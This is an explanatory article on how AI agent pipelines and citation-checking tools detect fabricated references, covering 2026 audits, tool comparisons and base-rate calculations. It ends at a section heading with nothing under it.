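# How AI agent pipelines check their sources, and where the checks fail

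## What retrievers and verifiers do in an agent pipeline

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, uses patterns in a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, compares these models to a phone's autocomplete, far more advanced but still apt to fill a gap with whatever fits the pattern, true or not. References are especially prone to this error because they follow a regular format (surnames, year, title, journal, pages). A model can reproduce that format from parametric memory, which is what it retains from training rather than what it looks up, even when no matching work exists. The result is called a hallucinated citation. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint, a Columbia University team prompted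 26 models to supply references for medical passages. Business News This Week's *Fake references are not only a medical problem* (2026), a reprint of the university's press release, reports that the models fabricated 55% of the references.

Developers' usual remedy is retrieval, in which a search component fetches documents and the model then writes with their text in its input. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a search engine or a database, in a loop, issuing a command, reading the result and then issuing the next. Many systems that write research reports chain several agents together, each doing part of the job. In such a pipeline, the retriever searches for sources and passes their text or records to the other components. The verifier decides whether a citation is real, or whether it supports its claim. Both may run on the same model with different instructions, or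 the verifier may be an ordinary program that compares strings of text.

### One sentence from question to check

In an invented example, someone asks whether regular walking prevents falls in old age. The retriever receives the question, often after another component has rewritten it as search terms, and sends it to a search engine or a scholarly database. The search returns a list of records with titles, authors, dates, identifiers and perhaps abstracts. The retriever opens some of the works and passes on their text, or only the record and the abstract where a paywall blocks the rest. One of the works is a 2021 trial by Moreau and Lind.

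A summarising agent receives the text of the trial, about twenty pages, and passes on two lines of notes recording that, among people over 70, the walking group had a third fewer falls. The writing agent receives those two lines and notes on a dozen other works, but not the trial itself. It drafts the sentence "Regular walking cuts falls among people over 70 by a third" and attaches the reference to Moreau and Lind. The verifier receives the sentence and the reference and returns a pass, a flag or "cannot tell". A flagged sentence goes back to the writing agent for repair, or on to a person.

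How much the verifier can check depends on what else it receives. If it gets only the sentence and the reference, it can look the work up in a database, but it must fetch the trial again to test the claim. If it also gets the two lines of notes, it can test whether the writing agent copied them faithfully, but it will miss any mistake the summarising agent made. A verifier with no search tool must rely on its parametric memory, which is also the source of hallucinated citations.

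*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows the same division of labour in a working system, which checked 111 million references from scientific papers. The team first extracted each reference and split it into fields such as author and title. The retriever was a search index built from two open catalogues of research, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which returned candidate works for each title. The verifier was a rule about how closely two titles must agree, which decided whether any candidate was a match. This first pass matched 95.1% of the references. Only afterwards did the team use a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to pick out entries that were unlikely to be academic references. Once the team had removed those and repaired badly extracted titles, the unmatched share was 1.54%, and a last lookup in Google Scholar found works that the two catalogues lack. About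 two thirds of the references that failed the first search were therefore not invented, but had failed because the software had extracted the title badly or because the item was something like a news article.

### Four questions about one citation

The invented sentence about walking can go wrong in four ways, and a test for one of them is blind to the next.

One check is whether the source exists. Suppose the reference to Moreau and Lind has a digital object identifier (DOI), the permanent code that publishers assign to an article. If the DOI leads nowhere and no database lists the title, the citation fails this check immediately.

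A verifier also needs to check that a citation's identifier opens the work the citation describes. If the identifier opens a real article about the drainage of clay soils instead, a program that tests only whether the link works will still pass the citation. Such mismatches are common. The Columbia paper *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* found thousands of suspected fabrications in which an invented title appeared beside an identifier that belonged to an unrelated paper.

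Another check is whether the source supports the claim. Suppose the code opens the right trial, with the right authors, title and year, but Moreau and Lind measured balance and never counted falls. The trial then doesn't support the sentence that cites it. Zhao and colleagues measured only non-existent titles, but they consider this misuse of real works more common and harder to detect.

Finally, a sentence can agree with its source and still be false. Suppose the trial does report a third fewer falls, but a clerk swapped the two groups' results. Comparing the sentence with its source can't reveal the error, so finding it takes other evidence, such as a second trial or a retraction notice.

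The term "existence check" covers both existence and identity, while a support check tests whether the source supports the claim. Neither tests whether the claim is true. Researchers divide these checks slightly differently. *MuninAI* (2026), a paper on an agent framework for research groups, credits Li and colleagues' CiteTracer system with separating "does this source exist?" from "does it support the claim?". Ansari divides the existence check further, into whether the work can be found, whether its authors, title and venue belong together, and whether the identifier leads to that same work.

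When a check finds no errors of one kind, it is easy to assume there are no errors of any kind. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (2026) is unusually careful about this. It reports that an automated screening of its first 26 references found no errors, but adds that the screening does not establish that the cited works support the claims beside them.

### How to count a verifier's mistakes

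Suppose a verifier checks 1,000 citations, of which 50 are bad, meaning they fail whichever test the verifier applies. The counts below are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | "Cannot tell" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad citations | 40 | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| Good citations | 19 | 901 | 30 | 950 |
| Total | 59 | 907 | 34 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all checked citations that are bad, here 50 of 1,000, or 5%. The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of bad citations that the verifier flags, 40 of 50, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of good citations that it wrongly flags, 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of flagged citations that are bad, 40 of 59, or 68%. Nearly a third of the flags therefore waste a reviewer's time, even though the verifier wrongly flags only 2% of good citations.

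Abstention is the verdict "cannot tell", which usually sends a citation to a person or to a further check. The verifier abstained 34 times here. Excluding those cases from the score raises the detection rate from 80% to 87% (40 of 46) with no change in the verifier. A published detection rate therefore means little unless the reader knows how abstentions were counted.

Precision in real use can be far lower than in the table. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) looked for hallucinated references in computing-education papers and started with 464 candidates. Conservative checking by hand confirmed 30 of them, a precision of about 6%.

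### How many fabricated references reach print

Three audits from 2026 supply most of the figures in circulation, and each counted something different.

*Fabricated citations*, a letter to The Lancet by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and colleagues (2026), examined 2.47 million papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026 in the open-access part of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. The team took the 97.1 million references that carried a PubMed identifier, fetched the record behind each identifier and compared it with what the citing paper had printed. Filters, one of them a language model, removed mismatches caused by garbled text or loosely abbreviated titles. The team then searched four databases for the remaining works and classed a reference as fabricated if none of the four held it. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least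 one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Three reviewers judged a sample of 500 entries without seeing the system's verdicts, and their judgments put its precision at 91%. The team did not estimate how many fabricated references the system missed.

The figure of 146,932 from Zhao and colleagues is a statistical estimate, not a count of individually identified references. Long before chatbots existed, some titles matched no database because of odd formatting or obscure sources, and their share was fairly stable until late 2022. The team used that share as a baseline and attributed the excess to language models, for three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and a 10% sample of PubMed Central. Their data ended in August 2025, so they assumed that the trend held to December to get an annual figure. They call it conservative because their matching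 is lenient and looks only at titles. The excess could in principle have other causes, though fields with more signs of machine-assisted writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44 across subfields of arXiv).

GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting machine-written text, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers that the AI conference NeurIPS accepted in 2025. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, explain that the company's tool flags any citation it cannot find online and that staff then check the flags by hand. They published a table of 100 confirmed cases, which, as it stood in June 2026, came from 51 different papers, or 1.05% of those scanned. The text higher up the page also gives 51, but the table's heading gives 53, a figure that Goldman (2026), in *NeurIPS, one of the world's top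 academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*, and Ansari both repeated. The company also claims to catch 99 of every 100 flawed citations, but it gives no test data for this rate and promotes the tool on the same page.

These rates can't be compared directly. Two of the audits cover PubMed Central. Zhao and colleagues estimated that 0.27% of references there were hallucinated in August 2025, or 8,140 that month, which is twice as many as Topaz and colleagues counted over more than three years. The Lancet letter by Topaz and colleagues reports 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers for the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 0.013% of the references checked, a rate about twenty times lower. Part of the gap must come from the 23% of references that Topaz and colleagues excluded because they had no PubMed identifier, since any invented references among them were never counted. They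 also covered only the open-access part of the archive and counted a reference as fabricated only if an individual search failed to find it, whereas Zhao and colleagues' statistical excess includes anything that has become harder to match since 2022. Nobody has measured how much each difference contributes.

*Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) found at least two likely hallucinated references in roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025. GPTZero's list includes 51 papers, about one in a hundred, even though a single hallucinated citation was enough for a paper to be listed. GPTZero wrote that it had found hundreds of these citations but published 100, so the count of 51 is not a good estimate of how many papers are affected.

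The figures also differ because studies define hallucinated citations differently. Shmatko and colleagues count a real paper with invented co-authors as hallucinated, whereas an audit that looks only for missing titles will accept it. They exclude dead links as a plausible human error, but *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) classes a reference with a dead DOI as a "phantom". Some widely repeated figures count citations that had been flagged but not yet confirmed as hallucinated. For example, *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) cites 9,000 of 700,000 citations in submissions to another AI conference, ICLR 2026, but GPTZero had marked those 9,000 for checking by hand.

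Comparisons over time within a single audit are more reliable, because the method stays the same from year to year, and they consistently show an increase. The rate in the Lancet letter rose more than twelvefold between 2023 and early 2026. According to Business News This Week, the Columbia team's later audit of 500,000 papers in the physical sciences, engineering and computing found 1,135 fabricated references among 21.6 million with a DOI, and the share of papers affected rose from one in 1,600 in 2023 to one in 435 in the first quarter of 2026. Human review did little to stop them. When Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, 85.3% of the hallucinated citations were still there. It is less clear whether the rise has continued, because these counts all end by March 2026, and in late November Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads*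 (2026) ran under the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past".

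## Checking whether a cited source exists

The audits of published papers found invented references long after submission. A pipeline can run the same kind of check while it is still writing. Web addresses are the easiest to check, because a program can request the page and examine the response.

A web server answers each request with a three-digit status code. Code 200 means the server is sending the page, and 404 means it has no page at that address. Code 403 means the server refuses the request, as many publishers' sites do when a visitor looks like a program. A 404 doesn't prove that a language model invented the address, since real pages often disappear. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, distinguish vanished pages from invented ones by looking up each address in the Wayback Machine,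 a public archive of old copies of web pages. A copy from any date shows that the page once existed, and if the archive has none, the page probably never existed.

The program urlhealth checks cited URLs in 83 lines of code. It first sends a HEAD request, which fetches the status code without the page, and sends an ordinary request if the server rejects the first. If the code is 200, it labels the URL "live". If the code is 404, it looks for a copy in the Wayback Machine and labels the URL "dead" if it finds one and "likely hallucinated" if it doesn't. If it gets any other code or no answer, it labels the URL "unknown", and a person has to check it. The program doesn't use a language model, so the check takes little compute and doesn't depend on knowledge stored in a model's weights.

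A "live" result means only that something loaded. Some sites redirect a mistyped address to their home page and return code 200, so an invented address on one of those sites can pass the check.

### How many cited addresses lead nowhere

Rao and colleagues ran a slightly broader version of this check on two collections, DRBench and ExpertQA. DRBench has 100 research questions in Chinese and English, and its makers had already collected answers from 23 systems. Rao and colleagues analysed ten of those systems, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. They report 53,090 addresses in total, but their counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269, so the larger figure probably includes systems they left out. ExpertQA has 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields, for which three models with web search produced 168,021 addresses.

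On DRBench, 5.4% to 18.5% of cited addresses failed to load, depending on the system, and 3.0% to 13.3% also had no copy in the archive. The paper's headline claim that models hallucinate 3–13% of cited addresses is based only on DRBench. For ExpertQA, the paper reports only the share that failed to load, which was 8.2% overall and ranged from 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The ExpertQA addresses came from the search tools' records of the pages they had returned, not from the text of the answers, so the failures may reflect dead pages in search indexes more than invented addresses.

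None of these figures covers a model released in 2026. The DRBench systems, which include Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, date from 2024 and the first half of 2025. The newest model in the ExpertQA test, GPT-5.1, came out in November 2025.

Rao and colleagues also conclude that "deep research" agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports, invent a larger share of their addresses than models that search once. The pooled rates are 10.7% and 4.8%. But there were only two such agents, and Google's supplied almost three quarters of their addresses. Google's agent had the highest rate of any system tested, 13.3%, and gave 113 addresses per question. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than six of the eight ordinary search models. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened, though they could not look inside it. If they are right, an agent's design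 affects how often it invents addresses more than the length of its reports does.

### Whether the hallucination rates are lower bounds

Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative lower bounds. That would be true if the method's errors could only cause it to miss invented addresses, and some errors do have that effect. The study didn't count 403 responses, which mean access was refused, as failures. But a publisher's site that blocks programs will often return a 403 for real and invented addresses alike. On ExpertQA, 403s made up 6.6% to 17.0% of addresses, depending on the model. The team later opened 600 "unknown" addresses in an automated browser. About a third showed a real page, 11% were dead, and 57% ended at a paywall or some other barrier. The team counted the blocked addresses as not dead, even though a barrier shows only that the site is working.

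Other errors inflate the rates. The Wayback Machine has never copied the whole web, so a real page that vanished before it was archived counts as invented. The paper is inconsistent about this. It acknowledges the overcount in a footnote, but claims in the methods section that gaps in the archive make invented addresses look like vanished pages, which is backwards. In an appendix, it accepts that errors could go both ways, then argues that undercounting is the larger problem because 89% of the "unknown" addresses were live or blocked. That figure comes from an audit of addresses the study had already set aside, so it can't show how many of the unarchived ones were real. The study also looked up addresses in the archive after almost any kind of error code, whereas the released tool does so only after a 404. An unarchived page could therefore be counted as a "hallucination" because its server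 was briefly down. The same could happen if a program cut off the end of a long address when copying it from the answer.

A rough calculation shows how much the archive's coverage matters. Suppose the archive holds a copy of some share *c* of the real pages that have vanished. The share of addresses that are truly invented is then

invented = failed to load − (failed but archived ÷ *c*).

For OpenAI's agent, 10.1% of addresses failed, including 6.6% that had an archived copy. The formula gives the published 3.5% if the archive's coverage is complete, 1.9% if coverage is 80%, and zero if it is about 65%. Google's agent is still at 10.5% with 65% coverage, because most of its failed addresses had no archived copy. The paper doesn't report the archive's coverage. Gaps in the archive are unlikely to explain Google's high rate, but they could explain most of the low rates for OpenAI's agent and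 the two Claude models.

### Letting a model correct its own addresses

Rao and colleagues then gave three models urlhealth as a tool and had them check and replace their own addresses while answering 435 of the ExpertQA questions. The share of addresses that failed to load fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a separate table that counts all the addresses each model proposed, GPT-5.1's figure is higher, at 2.4% (0.6% dead and 1.8% likely hallucinated). The paper doesn't reconcile the two sets of figures. Between 10% and 20% of addresses remained "unknown" for every model.

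A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, did much worse in a preliminary run. It called the tool, received the flags and proposed the same addresses again. After up to 14 rounds, its answers still contained 48 hallucinated addresses, and 7.5% of its final addresses failed to load. A pipeline can avoid that failure by having an ordinary program, rather than the model, delete flagged addresses before it sends the answer.

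A model told to replace a dead link only has to find one that loads. The experiment didn't test whether the replacement supports the sentence that cites it.

### From a line in a reference list to a verdict

Checking a scholarly reference takes more steps than checking a web link, because the reference often has no web address and a single detail can be wrong while the rest are right.

The verifier first has to split the reference into title, authors, journal or conference, year and identifier. This is harder in a PDF, where a reference may run across two columns or two pages. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, measured how often three versions of their extractor got each field right. A parser built from fixed rules read the authors correctly 85.6% of the time. Having a language model reread the text raised that to 98.2%, and showing the model an image of the printed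 reference raised titles from 96.5% to 98.5% and identifiers from 93.1% to 96.5%. Even the best version misread about one identifier in 29, and later steps cannot distinguish a misread DOI from a fabricated one.

If the reference has a DOI, the verifier fetches the record registered under it. It also searches one or more databases for the title, because many references have no DOI and a work may exist even if the DOI cited for it is wrong. Both lookups return candidate records.

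The verifier then compares the reference with each candidate, field by field. It has to ignore harmless differences such as capital letters, initials in place of first names and "Proc." for "Proceedings". Some tools add the fields up into a single score, and the choice of weights can let bad references through. The AtomGPT reference checker, which Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Hallucination Detector*, scores the title, authors and journal from 0 to 100 and combines them as

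score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × journal.

A score of 80 or more counts as "verified". If the extractor finds no authors or no journal, the tool substitutes the title's score for the missing one. Neralla and colleagues tested the tool on the 100 confirmed fabrications that GPTZero had published from NeurIPS papers, and it marked six as verified. One had a perfect title match, no readable journal and only a third of its authors' surnames in the matching record. It scored 83.3, with 60 points for the title, 8.3 for the authors and 15 for the missing journal, based on the title's score. Two others had no readable authors, so their titles determined almost all of their scores.

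Judging by the data, the weights should be close to the reverse of what they are. Of the 47 references that the tool called likely hallucinated and had authors for, 45 scored below 30 on authorship, while titles often scored high even for fakes. Neralla and colleagues suggest letting a low authorship score override the other scores. They also warn that the language model used for extraction can parse the same reference differently from one run to the next, which occasionally changes the verdict.

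### A real DOI on the wrong title

Suppose a draft cites "Sleep loss and errors in hospital drug charts", a 2023 article by Brandt and Okafor in *Scientific Reports*, and gives a DOI. The article is made up for this example, but the DOI is real and belongs to "Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT", which Walters and Wilder published in the same journal and year.

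The DOI link works, but the record registered under it matches only the citation's journal and year, not its title or authors. The DOI and the title therefore don't belong together, but the verifier can't yet determine which is wrong.

When a cited DOI leads to a different paper, a title search can help show whether the cited work exists. If a database lists "Sleep loss and errors in hospital drug charts" by Brandt and Okafor under another DOI, the work is real and the pipeline can correct the citation and continue. If several databases have nothing like it, the reference is probably a fabrication that looks valid because its DOI belongs to a real paper.

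A verifier that only searches for titles will catch the fabricated work but miss the wrong DOI on a real one. A reader who follows that DOI will reach a paper about ChatGPT instead of the cited work.

### Kinds of reference error

Researchers have sorted these errors in several ways. Ansari classified 66 of the same 100 NeurIPS citations as complete inventions and 27 as real references with corrupted details. Four had a real identifier that pointed to another work, as in the example, and two had placeholder authors such as "John Doe".

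*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) groups errors by the part of the citation they affect. A title may have one technical term swapped for a related one, be a fluent paraphrase, or be entirely made up. An author list may have a name added, missing or garbled, or be entirely false. The venue, year or identifier may also be wrong. *CiteAudit* doesn't count missing page numbers or odd capitalisation as hallucination.

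The scheme of Li and colleagues is the most detailed, with 12 codes in three classes. It belongs to their verifier, CiteTracer.

| Class | Code | What the verifier finds |
|---|---|---|
| Real | R1 | Every field matches |
| Real | R2 | Only the formatting differs, such as initials or an abbreviated venue |
| Real | R3 | "et al." replaces part of the author list |
| Potential | P1 | An author appears under a nickname or another spelling |
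| Potential | P2 | The source is a blog post, code repository or other non-academic item |
| Potential | P3 | No database records the volume, pages, publisher or place given |
| Hallucinated | H1 | Wrong title |
| Hallucinated | H2 | Wrong authors, including a changed order |
| Hallucinated | H3 | Wrong journal or conference |
| Hallucinated | H4 | Wrong year |
| Hallucinated | H5 | An identifier that fails or leads to another work |
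| Hallucinated | H6 | A database contradicts the volume, pages, publisher or place |

The codes are useful because different faults need different repairs. A wrong year needs one correction, but a reference with a false title, false authors and a dead DOI should be removed. Real-world fabrications usually have several faults. Those that CiteTracer detected in rejected conference papers had 2.24 codes on average.

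The word "hallucinated" is misleading for some of these codes, because people also mistype years and drop co-authors, and the code doesn't identify who made the error. Li and colleagues ask that nobody treat a bibliographic error as evidence of misconduct.

### How CiteAudit and CiteTracer reach a verdict

Both systems use a team of agents for the steps above, and both start with the sources that take the fewest resources to query. They differ most in how they compare fields and handle doubtful cases.

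In CiteAudit, an extractor reads the PDF and fills in the fields for each reference. A memory agent then looks for a similar reference among those already verified. If it finds none, a web search agent opens the top Google results, and a judge (the language model Gemini 3 Flash) checks whether any of them matches the reference. If none does, another agent fetches records from Google Scholar, publishers and similar sources, and the judge checks again. CiteAudit has only two verdicts, so if there is still no match, it labels the reference "fake".

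The judge's instructions require every content word in an academic work's title to match, allowing differences only in case, punctuation, spacing and hyphens. The order of authors doesn't matter, and the dates of a preprint and its published version may differ by up to two years. The judge can't count an entry in another paper's reference list as evidence that a source exists, because fabricated references spread by copying.

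CiteAudit defines a reference as fake if it fails any one of five yes-or-no tests, for title, authors, identifier, venue and year. The published instructions don't fully implement this definition. They give the judge the title, authors, venue and year but no identifier, and the final rule depends on the title and authors. A real work cited with another work's DOI would apparently pass.

CiteTracer explicitly includes the DOI when it compares a reference with the records it finds. It first searches a store of records copied from DBLP, a computer-science bibliography, and adds every reference it verifies to that store. It then follows any link in the reference, searches eight scholarly databases in parallel, and finally searches the general web. After each stage, it compares the fields and stops if the evidence supports the verdict "real".

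Most of the comparison needs no language model. Fixed rules tidy each field and mark it as a match, a mismatch or missing. A reference passes at this stage only if a single record matches every field it gives, so one that pairs a paper's title with another paper's authors doesn't pass. In the team's benchmark of 2,450 test references, these rules settled 61.7%. Another 34.7% went to one of three judges, each a language model with instructions for one class. The whole system handled about one reference every two seconds.

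CiteTracer abstains by classing a reference as "potential", and Li and colleagues show that this class needs special handling. When they replaced the three judges with one general judge and left retrieval unchanged, the class's score on a measure combining precision and detection rate fell from 95.8 to 20.8 out of 100. The general judge was still far better at separating good references from bad ones than at recognising doubtful ones.

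However, the class covers only spelling variants of names, non-academic sources and minor details that no database records. If the system finds no evidence at all for a scholarly work, it sends the work to the judge for hallucinated references instead. A genuine chapter in an obscure book may therefore still receive the harshest label, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete databases can cause wrong accusations. The boundary between P3 and H6 also depends on database coverage. The same made-up page range is "potential" if no database lists pages for that paper and "hallucinated" if one does.

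The trade-off between the two systems shows in how they handle web sources. CiteAudit accepts a blog post or dataset page if the cited title appears on it as a heading or faithfully describes it. CiteTracer sends such items to a person under P2, and Li and colleagues left them out of its test references because they regarded them as a matter of routing. A check like urlhealth would add evidence of whether a page that no longer loads ever existed, which neither system's paper describes.

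### Whether CiteAudit's shortcut passes an altered title

The memory step in CiteAudit saves time, but it may undo the judge's strict rule on titles. The system turns the reference into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares this embedding with that of every stored reference. If the closest one has a cosine similarity above 0.92 (1 would mean that the two lists point in the same direction), CiteAudit accepts the reference without running a search or sending it to the judge.

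A citation of the real article by Walters and Wilder could change "bibliographic citations" in the title to "legal citations" and still have the right authors, journal, year and DOI. The judge would reject this title under the word-by-word rule because one word in ten is different. But if the true reference is already in memory, the similarity between the two embeddings seems likely to be above 0.92, because the texts are nearly identical and the changed word is close in meaning to the original. The similarity also depends on the embedding model.

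Shi and colleagues report no test of this. They give no similarity scores for altered titles and don't separate references accepted through memory from those accepted by the judge. One of their case studies shows the system catching a slightly altered title, but they don't say whether the correct reference was in memory. The question can't be settled from their overall results either, because a benchmark run that starts with an empty memory would seldom use the shortcut.

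The risk should grow with use. A new installation has few stored references, so nearly everything reaches the judge. A service that has checked a million references will have stored correct references for most well-known papers, and those are the papers whose titles models are likely to get slightly wrong. The same faulty reference could therefore fail one month and pass the next. Two real papers with almost the same title and authors, such as the two parts of a series, might also be mistaken for each other.

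Shi and colleagues could test this directly with their benchmark, which contains 1,000 references, each made by altering the title of a real one. They could load the originals into memory and count how many altered versions score above 0.92.

Comparing fields after a memory hit would remove the problem with little extra work. According to its main description, CiteTracer does this and treats stored records like any other evidence, but an appendix on speed suggests that some memory hits end the check before the comparison. AtomGPT's weighted score has the same weakness even without a memory. When the authors and journal match fully, they contribute 40 points, so the reference counts as verified with a title similarity of only 67.

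### Five tools on the same references

Developers usually test a verifier on material they chose themselves. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran five current tools on the same 104 references, taken from three scholarly documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 71 good and 33 with problems, including wrong titles, mismatched authors, faulty DOIs and works they couldn't verify. The precision figures below are calculated from their counts.

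| Tool | Bad references flagged (of 33) | Good references flagged (of 71) | Precision of flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one bad reference but flagged half of the good ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed nearly half of the bad references. For four of the tools, about half the flags were wrong. HalRef did no better than chance. It flagged 77 of the 104 references and caught about 24 bad ones, the number expected from picking 77 at random. The input format may partly explain this, because HalRef's developer built it for papers in the format of one family of language-technology conferences.

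Hallucinator searches more than eight databases. HalluCiteChecker searches local copies of only three, all strongest in computing and related fields, but it wrongly flagged fewer good references, so the number of databases doesn't explain the ranking.

The sample is small, and 26 of the 33 bad references came from a single document, so differences of a few percentage points between tools aren't meaningful. The tools also took different inputs (whole PDFs, single references or structured files), and some report partial matches and warnings while others give only a yes or no. Still, there are far too many false alarms to be due to sampling chance. Badalova and Mayr conclude that the tools are suitable for a first screening and that a person should check whatever the tools flag.

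They name faulty extraction from PDFs as one of the main causes, along with incomplete databases and limits on how often a program may query them, but they don't count how many errors came from each. Li and colleagues ran CiteTracer on the same benchmark in two forms, which gives some idea of the size of the extraction problem. When CiteTracer received the references as structured records, with every field already labelled, it flagged 34 of 1,023 genuine references as hallucinated. When it had to read them from PDFs, it flagged 69 of 1,015, about twice the rate. A pipeline that writes its own reference list can avoid extraction errors by passing the structured records straight to the verifier.

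## What a flag is worth when fabricated references are rare

In Badalova and Mayr's comparison of five tools, about half the flags from most tools were wrong, even though nearly a third of the references were bad. Published papers contain far fewer bad references. When Russinovich and colleagues audited accepted papers from four computing conferences, they usually classed fewer than 1% of references as likely hallucinated. In such papers, a verifier raises more false flags for each fabrication it catches, because there are many more good references it can flag by mistake.

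### From error rates to precision

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the precision of flags. Let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate. The chance that a randomly chosen reference is bad and gets a flag is *d* × *b*. The chance that it is good and gets a flag is *f* × (1 − *b*). Every flag belongs to one of these two groups, so

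precision = (*d* × *b*) ÷ (*d* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*)).

Suppose 20 of 1,000 references (2%) are bad and 980 are good. A weaker verifier catches 90.6% of bad references and wrongly flags 15.4% of good ones. It raises about 18 true flags (0.906 × 20) and 151 false ones (0.154 × 980), so only 11% of its flags are right. A stronger verifier catches 99.0% of bad references and wrongly flags 3.7% of good ones. It raises about 20 true flags and 36 false ones, so 35% of its flags are right.

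Both examples are fair to current tools. The weaker verifier wrongly flags a smaller share of good references than any of the five that Badalova and Mayr tested, and the stronger one roughly matches CiteTracer's best result.

The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, again per 1,000 references.

| Bad references | Weaker verifier: true / false flags | Precision | Stronger verifier: true / false flags | Precision |
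|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5 / 153 | 3% | 5 / 37 | 12% |
| 2% | 18 / 151 | 11% | 20 / 36 | 35% |
| 6.6% | 60 / 144 | 29% | 65 / 35 | 65% |
| 25% | 227 / 116 | 66% | 248 / 28 | 90% |

When the share of fabricated references falls from 2% to 0.5%, the number of true flags falls by three quarters, but the number of false flags hardly changes because almost all the references are good in both cases. At 0.5%, even a verifier that never misses a fabrication needs a false-positive rate of about 0.5% for half its flags to be right. Reducing false alarms therefore matters much more than catching the last few fabrications. Per 1,000 references, perfect detection would add less than one true flag to the weaker verifier's results, while matching the stronger verifier's false-positive rate would remove 116 false ones.

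The two higher base rates come from legal drafting. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 prompts for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT models. GPT-3.5 hallucinated around 25% of its case citations. The rate fell to 1.23% for the best release of GPT-4o, from mid-2024, but rose to 6.57% for GPT-5.1, the newest model tested. A flag from the same verifier is therefore much more likely to be correct on a chatbot's raw draft than on a paper that people have already reviewed.

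An agent pipeline can fall at either end of the table. If its writing agent recalls references from parametric memory, many will be bad. If a program lets it cite only records that the retriever returned, almost none will be invented. Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, took 100 references from two academic search tools of the second kind, Consensus and Undermind, and ran them through an automated checker. The checker marked seven as particularly suspicious. Tay found that all seven were real works, so the precision of those flags was zero. The sample is small and informal, but the result fits the formula, which gives a low precision when almost no references are fabricated.

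Larger checks of published papers also produce mostly false alarms. In *Testing Our Foundations*, about 6% of the suspicious references proved to be hallucinated, while most were metadata mismatches, valid variants or ordinary irregularities. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* covers 5,514 citations in survey papers about AI. An automated pipeline classed 939 of them (17%) as "phantom", but attributed 78.5% of these to parsing errors and 16.4% to dead DOIs. Only the remaining 5.1%, about 48 citations, had no reasonably similar record in the databases, and that classification was also automated.

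Low base rates also mean that small error rates can distort an audit's results. Suppose an audit classes 0.5% of references as hallucinated, but its filters missed false alarms on 0.3% of all good references. The true rate is then only about 0.2%, and most of the references the audit classed as hallucinated are real works.

### Rates per reference and rates per paper

Conferences reject whole papers, and the share of papers with a bad reference is higher than the share of references that are bad. If 0.5% of references are bad and they fall at random, a paper with 40 references has a 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or 18%, chance of containing at least one. In practice, bad references cluster, because an author who pastes in one unchecked reference often pastes in several. The 30 hallucinated references reported in *Testing Our Foundations* came from 14 papers, and Russinovich and colleagues found some bibliographies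 with five or more. Clustering lowers the share of papers with at least one bad reference, but it can raise the share with several. A rate below 1% per reference is therefore compatible with Russinovich and colleagues' finding that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 had two or more.

False flags add up in the same way. The stronger verifier would raise an average of 1.5 false flags on a paper with 40 good references. If its errors fell at random, 78% of such papers would get at least one false flag, and with the weaker verifier nearly all of them would. In practice, the errors cluster in papers that cite obscure books or works in other languages, so fewer papers would be falsely flagged, but those papers would get several flags each.

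More cautious tools do better. GPTZero flagged 9,000 of the 700,000 citations in ICLR 2026 submissions, so its false-positive rate was at most about 1.3%. But at 1.3%, two in five papers with 40 genuine references could still get a false flag. A conference that rejected every flagged paper would mostly reject papers with no fabricated references.

### What conferences, arXiv and courts do with flags

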